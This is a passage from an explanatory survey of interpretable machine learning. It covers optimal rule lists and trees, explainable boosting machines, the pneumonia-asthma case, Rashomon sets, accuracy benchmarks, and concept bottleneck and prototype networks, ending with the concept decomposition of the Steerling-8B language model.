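where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules before the final default, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

Trying every list is impractical, because a hundred candidate conditions already allow about 94 million sequences of four rules. CORELS avoids most of this work with branch and bound, a technique that discards many lists at once. Suppose the best list found so far for the lender has three rules and gets 15% of the records wrong, so $R = 0.18$. CORELS then reaches lists that begin with two particular rules, and these two alone misclassify 17% of all records. Later rules apply only to borrowers who match neither of the first two, so they cannot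 correct those errors. Every list that begins this way therefore has an $R$ of at least $0.17 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.19$, and CORELS can reject them all without examining them.

Once the algorithm has tried or ruled out every list, the best one it found is provably optimal. On data sets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, CORELS usually found the optimal list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions, so it does not guarantee good predictions for new applicants. But if the optimal list is poor, the lender knows that no other list built from those conditions would have balanced error and length better on those records.

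### Greedy and optimal trees

A decision tree applies a test to a case, follows the branch that matches the result, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The same model can be written as a tree or as a rule list. CORELS differs from the usual ways of learning trees, such as CART and C4.5, in how it searches for a model.

Those older algorithms are greedy. They try every available question on all the records and keep the one that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. They then repeat this within each of the resulting groups. A common measure of how mixed a group is, when a share $p$ of its members defaulted, is the entropy

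$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is zero when all the members had the same result and highest when half of them defaulted. The algorithm picks the question that leaves the lowest average entropy. It may prune branches at the end, but it never reconsiders its first question. This is fast, but two questions may be useless separately and still separate the groups perfectly when combined, and a greedy algorithm can pass over both.

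An optimal search compares whole trees to find the one that minimises the error plus a penalty for each leaf. It uses bounds like those in CORELS to discard most of the possibilities. GOSDT, the algorithm in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), proves that its tree is the best one or, if stopped early, reports how far from the best the current tree might be. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to ten points more accurate on some data sets.

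Optimal search is manageable with tens of features but difficult with hundreds. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most harm near the root of the tree and very little near the leaves, where few records and few further questions remain. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly near the root and greedily below it. It runs over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods with almost no loss of accuracy. However, when Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

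### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Scoring systems, rule lists and the trees described above all rely on thresholds. An income of 34,999 costs the applicant a point and one of 35,000 does not. Generalised additive models replace the thresholds with curves. Each feature has a curve that gives its contribution at every value, and the model adds the contributions up:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

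Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and the last sum covers a small set $P$ of pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. A person can read each pairwise term as a heat map. For a yes-or-no result, the sum is a score $s$ in log-odds, and the model converts it into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

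The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) introduced in *InterpretML*, a paper on Microsoft's software package of the same name. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out its training procedure in detail. For the lender it would go like this:

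1. Start with the same score for everyone. If 20% of past borrowers defaulted, this is $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$, which corresponds to a probability of 20%.
2. Calculate the error for each borrower, which is the difference between the actual result and the current estimate.
3. Fit a very small decision tree, with at most three leaves, to these errors using income alone. Multiply its output by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to the scores.
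4. Recalculate the errors and fit a tree using debts alone, then do the same for late payments. This completes one round. Continue for up to several thousand rounds, and stop early if predictions for a separate set of borrowers no longer improve.
5. Add together all the trees that use income. Since none of them uses anything else, their sum is a single curve for income. Do the same for the other features.
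6. For each pair of features, fit a small tree to the errors that remain. Keep the pairs that reduce the errors most, and train their terms in rounds as before.
7. Shift every curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add the differences to the constant.

Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Normally every tree can use any of the features, so the result cannot be split into one curve per feature. Restricting each tree to one feature makes the split possible. With a low learning rate, the order of the features hardly matters.

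The last step is necessary because raising the whole income curve by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 would not change any prediction. Effects can also shift between a feature's own curve and its pairwise terms. EBMs prevent this with a step called purification. According to *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023), this step ensures that each feature's curve contains the whole effect of that feature and nothing else.

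An EBM might give the loan applicant the same 0.71 probability of default by starting from a constant of −1.4 and adding 0.5 for income, 1.3 for debts, 0.4 for late payments, and 0.1 for the combination of income and late payments. The total is 0.9, and $1/(1+e^{-0.9}) \approx 0.71$. Debts contributed the most. If the debts curve is at −0.2 for debts of 35%, lowering the applicant's debts to that level would reduce the total to −0.6 and the probability to about 0.35. The loan officer can read this off the graph, and an executive can use the same graph to see how the bank treats debts in general.

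The graphs alone do not show which bumps are real. The usual way to check is to retrain the model many times on resampled data and see how much the curves vary. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that this takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to know which features matter. They propose replacing the sum of trees with a moving average, which lets them derive the uncertainty mathematically.

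### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. A less accurate system, trained on the same data, learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

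Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this pattern, which they thought was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually admitted these patients immediately, often to intensive care. The patients probably also noticed breathing problems sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

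The project's researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew ways to correct this. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women received similarly intensive treatment. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

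Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which nobody had noticed in the original project and which may have the same cause. An expert can set such a term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The odd shape of the heart rate graph showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered 0 for everyone they considered normal.

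Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should keep it. He also advises against deleting asthma from the data before training, because the model could then learn the same pattern through related features, such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it.

The corrected risk has to come from medical judgement, however, because the data contain little evidence about asthmatics who did not receive prompt treatment. Hsiao and colleagues faced a similar problem with an EBM that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. It had learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, contrary to what engineers know. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had slid at just two of them. Correcting this and other implausible patterns reduced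 accuracy by 4–5%. This drop doesn't show that the corrections were wrong, because the test sites came from the same earthquake and probably shared the same bias.

### Size, raw inputs and correlated features

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which an expert with enough patience can check one by one. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model with nearly 4,000 features and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Rather than examine all of it, they looked at the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients. For one patient with an estimated risk of 93%, these were mainly counts of recent hospital stays. Such a list accurately reports six of the numbers in the sum, but a doctor could not work through the whole calculation. A dangerous term like the one for asthma could go unnoticed if it ranked low when the terms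 were sorted by importance.

Readable models also need inputs that mean something individually, as income does. A single pixel of a photograph has no such meaning, so a curve showing how its brightness affects the score for "zebra" would be useless to a reader. Making the model sparse, so that it used only a few pixels, would not help either, and Rudin and colleagues question whether anyone would find such a classifier interpretable. For images, sound and text, they recommend neural networks with readable parts.

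Correlated features can make even a small model with meaningful inputs misleading. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated artificial data in which the result depended directly on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. A fourth feature, $X_3$, affected the result only through the others, and $X_5$ was roughly the square of $X_3$. An additive model had an average error of 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$. This difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the model with $X_3$ could easily conclude that $X_3$ directly affects the result.

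The lender could face the same situation, since heavy debts and late payments tend to occur together. One accurate scoring system might give most of its points for debts and another for late payments. Each would faithfully explain its decisions, but neither would show which factor causes people to default. An applicant would be led to pay off debts under the first system, and to wait for the late payments to drop off the record under the second. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their medical graphs, whose shapes would change if they added or removed a correlated feature and retrained the model.

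Zhang and colleagues suggest giving experts several good models to compare instead of one. For small trees, researchers can already compute or approximate the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose error plus size penalty is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. If every tree in the set uses debts, the lender has more reason to think that debts carry information the other inputs can't supply.

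## Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA illustrated its assumed trade-off with a graph in its 2016 call for proposals. The graph plotted learning performance against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the readable but inaccurate end. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", and neither axis has a scale. If the trade-off is real, a lender that replaces its neural network with a scoring system will misjudge more borrowers.

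When the programme closed in 2021, its managers reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra supervision, which may lead it to form better internal representations. They added that this may not always happen, and that researchers still had to work out when it does. Their suggestion applies to models that learn to give reasons with their answers, and it leaves open whether a model loses accuracy when it has to be small enough to read.

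### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as income or number of arrests. On such data, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list. Rudin also asks which algorithms DARPA's graph could have compared, since comparing a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of readable models.

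Another objection is that the graph seems to assume a fixed data set. In practice, analysts study a model's results, correct the data and train again, and a readable model makes faults easier to spot. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The gains came from showing the readable models to power engineers, whose comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. This is one researcher's account of one project, and nobody repeated the process with a black box. But the graph of heart rates in the pneumonia model similarly exposed a quirk in the data.

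Rudin's main example is COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues compared it with rule lists from CORELS on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, 46% of whom were charged with a new crime within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

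| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |
| Always predicting "no" | 54% | |

Both methods raised more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones. The rule lists show a possible cause, because they use only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had longer criminal histories, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

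The comparison is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and more than 130 factors did not make it more accurate in this county. It is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if its owner published it. The rule lists also had the advantage of being trained on records from the county where they were tested. Neither method was very accurate, since both were wrong about a third of the people.

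Rudin also gives practical reasons for preferring the short list. If staff get 1% of the 130 entries on COMPAS questionnaires wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake. Anyone reading a three-line list can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they are supposed to consider that separately.

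Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. One obstacle is that a company can't easily charge for a model of three rules that anyone can copy. Another is that readable models take more expertise to build.

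*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* is less optimistic, stating that readable models cannot adequately handle many interesting real-world problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. Rudin's proposed rule would also allow an opaque model whenever it is better, so the disagreement is about how often that happens.

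### Many models with almost the same error

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why it may happen rarely. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, extended from small trees to models of any kind:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models being considered, $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin within which a model counts as almost as good. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a Japanese film in which four accounts of a murder all seem reasonable.

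One example is a data set from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. It has 23 features describing people's credit history, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan.

| Model | What it consists of | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many trees that vote | 69.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | One weighted sum | 72.0% |
| Optimised decision tree | One tree with seven leaves | About 72% |
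| Neural network | Eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | Many trees added together | 72.3% |
| Sparse additive model | Curves for 11 features | 72.4% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | Weighted comparisons with past cases | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | One weighted sum | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Small readable models combined by another | 73.8% |

Results typically varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so most of the differences mean little. FICO released the data for a 2018 competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. The organisers thought no readable model would be accurate enough. One team entered the two-layer additive model instead of a black box and won a prize.

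These models are similarly accurate but rely on different features. One feature measures how much of their available credit people are using. Scrambling its values raises the error of logistic regression by 23% but does not affect the two-layer additive model. The lender can use this variety to look for a model that meets other requirements, such as that the estimated risk never falls as debts rise.

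### From noise to a simple model

Suppose 100 past borrowers had exactly the same file as the refused applicant, and 71 of them defaulted. Some of the 71 may have lost their jobs later, which the file could not show. A model has to make the same prediction for all 100, so it will be wrong about at least 29 of them, however complex it is. CORELS speeds up its search by counting these unavoidable errors, which lets it reject more rule lists without examining them.

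Outcomes are noisy in this sense when cases with the same inputs can turn out differently. According to Rudin and colleagues, noise leads to a large Rashomon set in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error depend more on which records happen to be in the sample.
2. Good performance on the training records therefore becomes a poorer guide to performance on new ones, and a flexible model can easily fit accidents of the sample.
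3. The analyst notices this when testing on other records and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In this simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best one.

The rest of the argument treats models as points in a space, where two models are close together if they make similar predictions. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$. If the Rashomon set has room for $k$ separate balls of radius $\delta$, it contains at least $k$ simple models, because each ball contains at least one. A larger set has room for more balls, so it is more likely to include a model that people can read.

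The assumption about distance is plausible for tabular data, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and a single deep tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees. But researchers have proved the link between noise and large Rashomon sets only in specific cases. The pressure to simplify in step 3 should also weaken as the lender collects more records, because the effects of noise average out. Finally, the argument implies only that a simple model falls within the margin. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year might care about a margin of one percentage point, which is 1,000 decisions.

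The argument fails when a complicated rule determines every outcome without noise. Only a few models may then be nearly as accurate as the best one, and all of them may be complex. Anyone who fits a proxy faces this situation. The bank's network, for example, always gives the same output for the same file, so its outputs contain no such noise. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in explaining an existing model, even where none exists in predicting the real outcomes. A readable model might predict defaults as well as the network does but still imitate the network poorly.

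### Benchmarks from 2026

One loan data set isn't enough to tell how often readable models match the accuracy of less readable ones. Billa and colleagues used 216 real data sets, 137 with a number to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. Some methods were used on both, so there were 12 different methods in all. The researchers tuned each method separately for each data set, within limits meant to keep the models small. For example, ordinary decision trees could have at most six levels.

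Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers, while linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, but the results of most methods overlapped, and only naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly worse. All the methods count as interpretable, so the study can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model instead of a black box. But it shows that accuracy can depend heavily on which readable model is chosen, and that comparing a black box with a linear model may exaggerate the loss. Rudin makes the same criticism of Breiman, who believed that accurate models had to be complex but seems to have judged simple ones by linear models and greedy trees.

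*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six methods, including black boxes, on 24 real data sets and 16 artificial ones, all with yes-or-no outcomes. Two of the methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, are popular packages for boosted trees that can combine any features. Another, RuleFit, extracts rules from a set of trees and adds them up with weights. Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, builds a small model from patterns of one or two conditions and has two versions. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

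| Method | Mean AUC, real data | Mean components, real data | Mean rank, all 40 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 3,051 | 2.80 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 2,278 | 2.75 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 1,674 | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 | 3.85 |
| IAIML, relaxed version | 0.900 | 140 | 4.55 |
| IAIML, paired version | 0.898 | 134 | 3.85 |

EBMs were about as accurate as the two black boxes. Their average rank was slightly better, partly because they had a clearer lead on the artificial data. The compact methods lost about one point of AUC on the real data. For the lender, this would mean that out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, the compact model ranks about 90 correctly and LightGBM about 91.

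These are averages, and the gaps on individual data sets can be much larger. On one artificial set with two informative pairs among 100 features, the paired version of IAIML scored 0.960, the EBM 0.956 and XGBoost 0.881. Krishnamoorthy designed IAIML to find such pairs, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary data, but it does show that a black box can miss a pattern that a readable model finds.

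### Whether an EBM with 2,000 components is readable

Krishnamoorthy counted more components in the average EBM than in the average XGBoost model, a type of model generally considered unreadable. But the components counted for XGBoost were the leaves of its trees, while those counted for an EBM were the cells of the tables that store its curves and heat maps.

The real data sets have about 20 features on average, so a typical EBM would have around 20 graphs plus some heat maps. A loan officer who wants to know how the model treats debts can look at one curve, without reading each of its cells, and then check any heat map that includes debts. XGBoost has no such curve because its trees combine features. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that component counts only roughly indicate how much work it takes to check a model. For example, a typical RuleFit rule has three or four conditions, while an IAIML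 pattern has at most two.

Billa and colleagues classify EBMs as decomposable, meaning that each part can be understood by itself. They reserve "simulatable", in the strict sense that a person can work through the whole calculation, for trees and the formulas of symbolic regression. This seems fair, because a regulator could inspect 20 graphs in an afternoon and object to any of them, but an applicant could not use them to work out a decision as they could with a scoring system.

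Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The additive model with 11 curves for the FICO data meets this standard, but a large EBM may not. Krishnamoorthy's results suggest that the lender would lose a little accuracy by requiring a model that short.

### Tabular foundation models

These benchmarks compare readable models with boosted trees but leave out tabular foundation models, which are newer. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on many other tables. TabPFN, for instance, was trained on millions of artificial data sets. The lender gives it the past records together with a new application, and it makes a prediction in one pass, without first being trained on the lender's data. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) report in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that TabPFN-2.5 can handle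 50,000 records and matches complex ensembles that took four hours to tune.

EBMs may not match foundation models, even though they match boosted trees. Krishnamoorthy spent an average of only about eight seconds tuning LightGBM for each test, so the four-hour ensembles set a higher standard. A fair test would have to run EBMs and foundation models on the same data sets.

Researchers are also trying to make foundation models more readable. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last layer of one called TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes:

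$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past borrower $i$ defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In the main versions, a borrower's weight depends on the network's measure of their similarity to the applicant. An estimate of 0.71 means that borrowers who defaulted account for 71% of the total weight, and the loan officer can look up who they are. On 55 data sets, the modified model, KernelICL, performed about as well as existing foundation models.

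However, the officer can't see why those borrowers count as similar. The network converts each file into a list of learned numbers before comparing it with others, and that conversion is still opaque. KernelICL therefore has a readable last step, but it is not interpretable in the way a scoring system is. GAMformer, another foundation model, comes closer. It produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass, and a person can follow those curves to the prediction, even though the network that produced them is opaque.

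### Images, speech and text

None of these results shows that a readable model can replace a network that works on raw images, sound or text. Rudin's explanation is that such tasks usually have little noise. "Chair" is always a right label for a photograph that contains a chair, and a clear recording normally leaves little doubt about what the speaker said, whereas two borrowers with the same file can have different outcomes. The rule connecting the pixels or sound waves to the answer is also extremely complicated, so these tasks resemble the case in which the Rashomon argument fails.

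But noise can't be the whole explanation. Images of handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet nearly every method classifies them well. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between the digits. Conversely, the next word in a text is noisy in the same sense as a loan default, because a sentence can continue in many ways, but large neural networks predict it far better than small models do.

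The more basic difficulty is probably the assumption that every complex model can be approximated by a simple one. A short decision tree can approximate a deep one when both use inputs such as income and debts. But no short list of rules about individual pixels can approximate a network that recognises chairs, because a chair can appear anywhere in the picture and in any colour. A readable model would need inputs such as legs, seats and backs, which would first have to be detected in the image.

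## Neural networks built from readable parts

A neural network can detect legs, a seat and a back in a photograph, and a small readable model can then use those parts to decide whether the photograph shows a chair. This design falls between an interpretable model and a black box. How the network detects the parts remains opaque, but the readable model bases its decision only on parts that a person can name.

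### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a network $\phi$ scores the input $x$ on a list of named concepts, and a second function $\psi$ predicts the answer from these scores alone:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020. One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. If $\psi$ is linear, the last step is a weighted sum that anyone can check. For chairs, it might be

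$$s = 2\,c_{\text{legs}} + 3\,c_{\text{seat}} + 2\,c_{\text{back}} - 4.5$$

where $1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the probability that the picture shows a chair. Suppose the legs are in shadow, and the network returns 0.1 for the legs and 0.8 for both the seat and the back. Then $s = -0.3$ and the probability is 0.43, so the model answers "no chair". A person who can make out the legs sets that score to 1, and the probability rises to 0.82.

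The design is attractive mainly because it allows such corrections. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can change its score and see the resulting grade. Editing a saliency map or a proxy would not change the original model's answer.

Each training case needs concept labels $c_i$ as well as an answer $y_i$. Training the two parts together minimises one error for the answers and another for the concepts:

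$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[S_y\big(\psi(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\, S_c\big(\phi(x_i),\,c_i\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the concept labels. Someone has to choose the concepts and label the examples, and the model should not be able to use anything the chosen concepts leave out. For example, a model whose only concepts are legs, seats and backs should be unable to tell a chair from a sofa.

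### Concept leakage

In practice, it may learn to do so anyway. The network could give chair legs a score of 0.98 and sofa legs a score of 0.92. Both scores mean "legs present", but $\psi$ can put a large weight on the difference. This is concept leakage, where the scores carry information that their names do not convey. Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable, because someone who raises 0.92 to 1 to confirm the legs would unknowingly push the answer towards "chair".

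Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the concept's score still changes the output by exactly the amount the formula predicts, even though the concept's name is misleading. A test that only compares predicted and actual changes in the output will therefore miss the encoded gender information.

Training the two parts separately does not prevent leakage either. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They then used the two scores to classify the other digits as odd or even. Neither concept applies to any of those digits, so the scores should have been useless, but the classifier did better than chance.

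Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences that carry the extra information. It also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present, which can reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues instead trained $\psi$ on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use anything else in the scores. However, this means $\psi$ is not trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

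Concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, put the extra information in a separate set of unlabelled concepts and penalise any overlap with the labelled ones. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector rather than a single number, so more information can pass through the bottleneck. This recovers accuracy but allows more leakage.

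### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images, so nobody has to label concepts. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2018 for tasks such as recognising bird species. The network converts each patch of the image into a vector $z$ and compares it with each prototype $p_j$, a vector of the same length. The similarity of the image $x$ to a prototype is that of its best-matching patch:

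$$s_j(x) = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, while a squared distance of 3 gives about 0.3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

During training, the algorithm moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the species it represents. The network can then explain its answer with pairs of pictures, matching a bird's head to the head of a cardinal in the training set, for example, or its wing to that cardinal's wing. The network computes its answer from the same similarities that the explanation shows, so the explanation is faithful in that respect.

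The resemblance that a prototype-based network reports may not be one a person would see. Two patches count as similar if their vectors are close, and an opaque network computes the vectors. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to notice and made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach. They also found that a network could respond to traces of image compression, giving quite different similarity scores to patches that looked the same to people. In tests with people, participants' judgments of which patches were alike often differed from the networks' scores.

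One proposed fix is to train the network on noisy and compressed images, which can teach it to ignore those differences but not others. Meike Nauta and colleagues instead explained each match by altering an image's colour, shape, texture, contrast or saturation and measuring how much the similarity changed. A user might then learn that a match depends on the colour of the head and hardly at all on its shape. This makes the comparison clearer, but it is an experiment on the network after training, so the built-in explanation was not enough.

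### Self-explaining neural networks

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola's self-explaining neural network (2018) does not state a reason in words. It is closer to a linear model whose weights can change from case to case:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is the value of a concept, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight for this input. A lender's model could give debts a weight of 2 for a low-income applicant and 1 for a high-income applicant. A concept bottleneck with a linear last step would have to use the same weight for both.

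This flexibility could make the explanation empty. If every $h_i$ were always 1, the formula would still hold, but the network that computes $\theta$ would be doing all the work as an ordinary black box. Training therefore penalises weights that change quickly. For a small change in the input, the output should change almost as if the weights were fixed:

$$\nabla_x f(x) \approx \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)$$

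The matrix $J_h$ contains the slopes of the concepts with respect to the inputs. Where the condition holds, an applicant can treat the weights as a linear model that is valid for small changes to the application.

The concepts can be the raw inputs, as in the loan example, but for images the network usually learns them. Further penalties ensure that the concepts retain enough information to reconstruct the input and that only a few are active at once. People then name each concept by looking at the examples that activate it most, but those examples may not have an obvious feature in common.

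### Steerling-8B's library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B is an attempt to build a concept bottleneck into a general language model. Guide Labs released the weights of this eight-billion-parameter model in February 2026 and published the full paper in August. Steerling is a diffusion model that starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. Most language models instead write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from left to right.

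A list of concepts for all kinds of text is too long to write by hand, so Guide Labs built one automatically:

1. It divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and another language model, Mistral Small, tagged each chunk with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million distinct tags.
2. An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Mistral Small rated how coherent each one was, and about 17,000 failed.
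3. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters. Merging those with nearly the same meaning left over 33,000 concepts, and a few short lists, such as types of tone, brought the total to 33,732.
4. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The labels are rough, even though the library is large. Mistral Small also rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new text, and its average score was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". The system was built on Mistral Small's own tags, which could have biased its ratings, although people who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

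### Known, unknown and residual channels

Before a language model chooses a token, it has a hidden state $h$, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Steerling splits it into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_{i} k_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each known concept $i$ from the library has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The unknown channel works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains after the known and unknown channels.

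The last layer is linear, so the score (logit) of any token $y$ splits in the same way, with $W_y$ as that token's weights:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y$$

Suppose the next word is "mortgage", with a score of 9. A "home loans" concept might contribute 4 points, other known concepts 1, unknown concepts 3 and the residual 1. The final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, which keeps the list manageable.

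The decomposition is exact, but that is partly a matter of definition. The residual makes up any difference, so the equation would hold even if the concepts did nothing. Whether it is informative depends on training, which combines the usual language-modelling error with three others. One penalises wrong concept activations. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines its activations $k_{c,t}$ at the different tokens $t$ into the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once:

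$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens, and 0 elsewhere, give 0.6. A second error trains the unknown channel to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third penalises correlation between the two channels. Training also switches the residual off at random, to discourage the model from relying on it.

The earlier paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design without a residual. It rebuilds the hidden state from the known and unknown concepts alone, which makes a true bottleneck. But when Guide Labs trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters both ways, the version without a residual was clearly worse. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 36% for the version with one.

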